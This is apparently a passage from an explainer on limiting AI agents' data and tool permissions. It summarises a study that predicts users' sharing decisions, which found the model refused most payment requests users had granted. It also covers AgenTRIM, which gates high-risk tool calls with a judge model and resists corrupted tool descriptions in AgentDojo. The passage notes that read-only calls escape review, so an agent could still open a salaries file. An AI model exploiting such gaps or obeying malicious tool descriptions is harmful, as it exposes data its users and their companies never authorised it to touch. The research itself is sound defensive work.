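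Review works best on entries that look odd. An administrator who knows the sales report will probably ask why `salaries.csv` is on the list. They are less likely to question `reports/*`, which looks tidy, and they can't spot missing entries unless they know the job well. A busy agent's policy may also contain hundreds of entries, all justified only by the agent's past use of them.

### Learning from users' decisions

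Another reply is to learn from what people permit. A log of accesses doesn't record permission decisions, such as a user's refusal to share a passport number. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can predict such decisions.

In one study, 205 people in the United States were asked to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data with a tool, such as travel dates with a booking service. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask next time", "no, but ask next time" or "never". In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need, and participants were warned that this might happen.

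The model has two parts. The first compares a user with others who have made similar choices, as a film recommendation system does. The second is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which receives the user's earlier decisions, some facts about the user and the confident suggestions from the first part. Wu and colleagues tested the model on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants and counted only the answers "always" and "never". It matched the user's decision 85.1% of the time. It granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had granted.

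Users had granted 69% of these requests, so granting every request would have been right that often. Without any record of the user's earlier decisions, the model did no better, with an accuracy of 66.9%. Giving it the user's decisions on one to four earlier queries raised its accuracy to 77.7%. When the model answered only where it was most confident, its accuracy was 94.4%, but it decided just 25.9% of the requests and left the rest to the user.

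The model was nearly always right about hobbies and fitness goals, but it refused 87.5% of the requests for payment details that users had granted, so an assistant that followed it would often fail to pay for things. Participants gave a lasting answer to only about 45% of requests on average. The test left out the rest, where they wanted the assistant to ask again, and those are probably harder to predict.

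A more basic difficulty is that people's decisions are a poor guide to what a task needs, so an assistant that learned the participants' habits perfectly would overshare as they do. None of the participants shared exactly the necessary data throughout, and nine in ten shared unnecessary data in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. Participants agreed to share unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they recognised it as unnecessary.

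Still, a user may have the right to overshare their own data, and then the model's prediction is correct in the sense that matters to that user. An employee has no such right to share the company's customer list. Learning from decisions, rather than from what the agent touched, therefore helps only if the person who made them had the authority to do so. Wu and colleagues also asked about hypothetical situations, and they describe their assistant as a proof of concept.

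### Combining the tools' code with test runs

An agent's choices aren't written as code, but its tools usually are. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses both the code and recorded runs to establish which tools an agent has, and then restricts the tools while the agent works.

Before deployment, AgenTRIM reads the agent's source code and collects everything that looks like a tool, including tools on servers that the configuration files mention. This step is meant to miss nothing, so the list may contain false entries. For each candidate, a language model writes a request that should make the agent use the tool. AgenTRIM runs the agent on the request in a controlled environment and keeps the tool only if it appears in the trace. A language model then writes a new description of the tool from the inputs and outputs recorded in the trace. Finally, AgenTRIM guesses which tools the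 code search missed and tests those in the same way.

The code supplies a list of candidate tools and the runs confirm them, somewhat as PreGen proposes preconditions and PostGen checks them. These runs are deliberate tests, so they are better evidence than a log of whatever users happened to ask. But a tool drops off the list if no request triggers it, so the inferred footprint can still be too small.

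In 500 set-ups drawn from a pool of 20 tools, AgenTRIM missed 0.3% of the tools and reported none that weren't there. It found every tool in six further agents. The new tool descriptions were useful because developers' descriptions can be wrong or malicious. As Betser and colleagues corrupted more of the descriptions in AgentDojo, an ordinary agent completed fewer tasks, while the number completed by the agent with AgenTRIM remained stable.

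At run time, AgenTRIM sorts the tools into low-risk ones, which by default only read, and high-risk ones, which change something. What the agent can use depends on the calls it proposes at each step:

- If it proposes only low-risk tools, all the low-risk tools stay available.
- If it proposes only high-risk tools, just those become available.
- If it proposes a mixture, it gets the low-risk tools, and the high-risk calls have to wait.

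A language model then judges each high-risk call. Its input includes a short summary of the task's progress but none of the agent's own reasoning, so the agent can't pass on a faulty argument for the call. In the AgentDojo tests, this gave a lower rate of successful attacks than the benchmark's built-in defences, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without AgenTRIM. It also took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much.

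AgenTRIM avoids much of the problem with oversteps because it doesn't treat past use as permission. It uses runs to learn what each tool does, and decides on each high-risk call from the user's request and the progress so far. But it infers only tools, not the files or accounts they touch. At any step where the sales agent proposed only to read, the agent would have every read-only tool, so it could still open `salaries.csv` without the judge reviewing the call.
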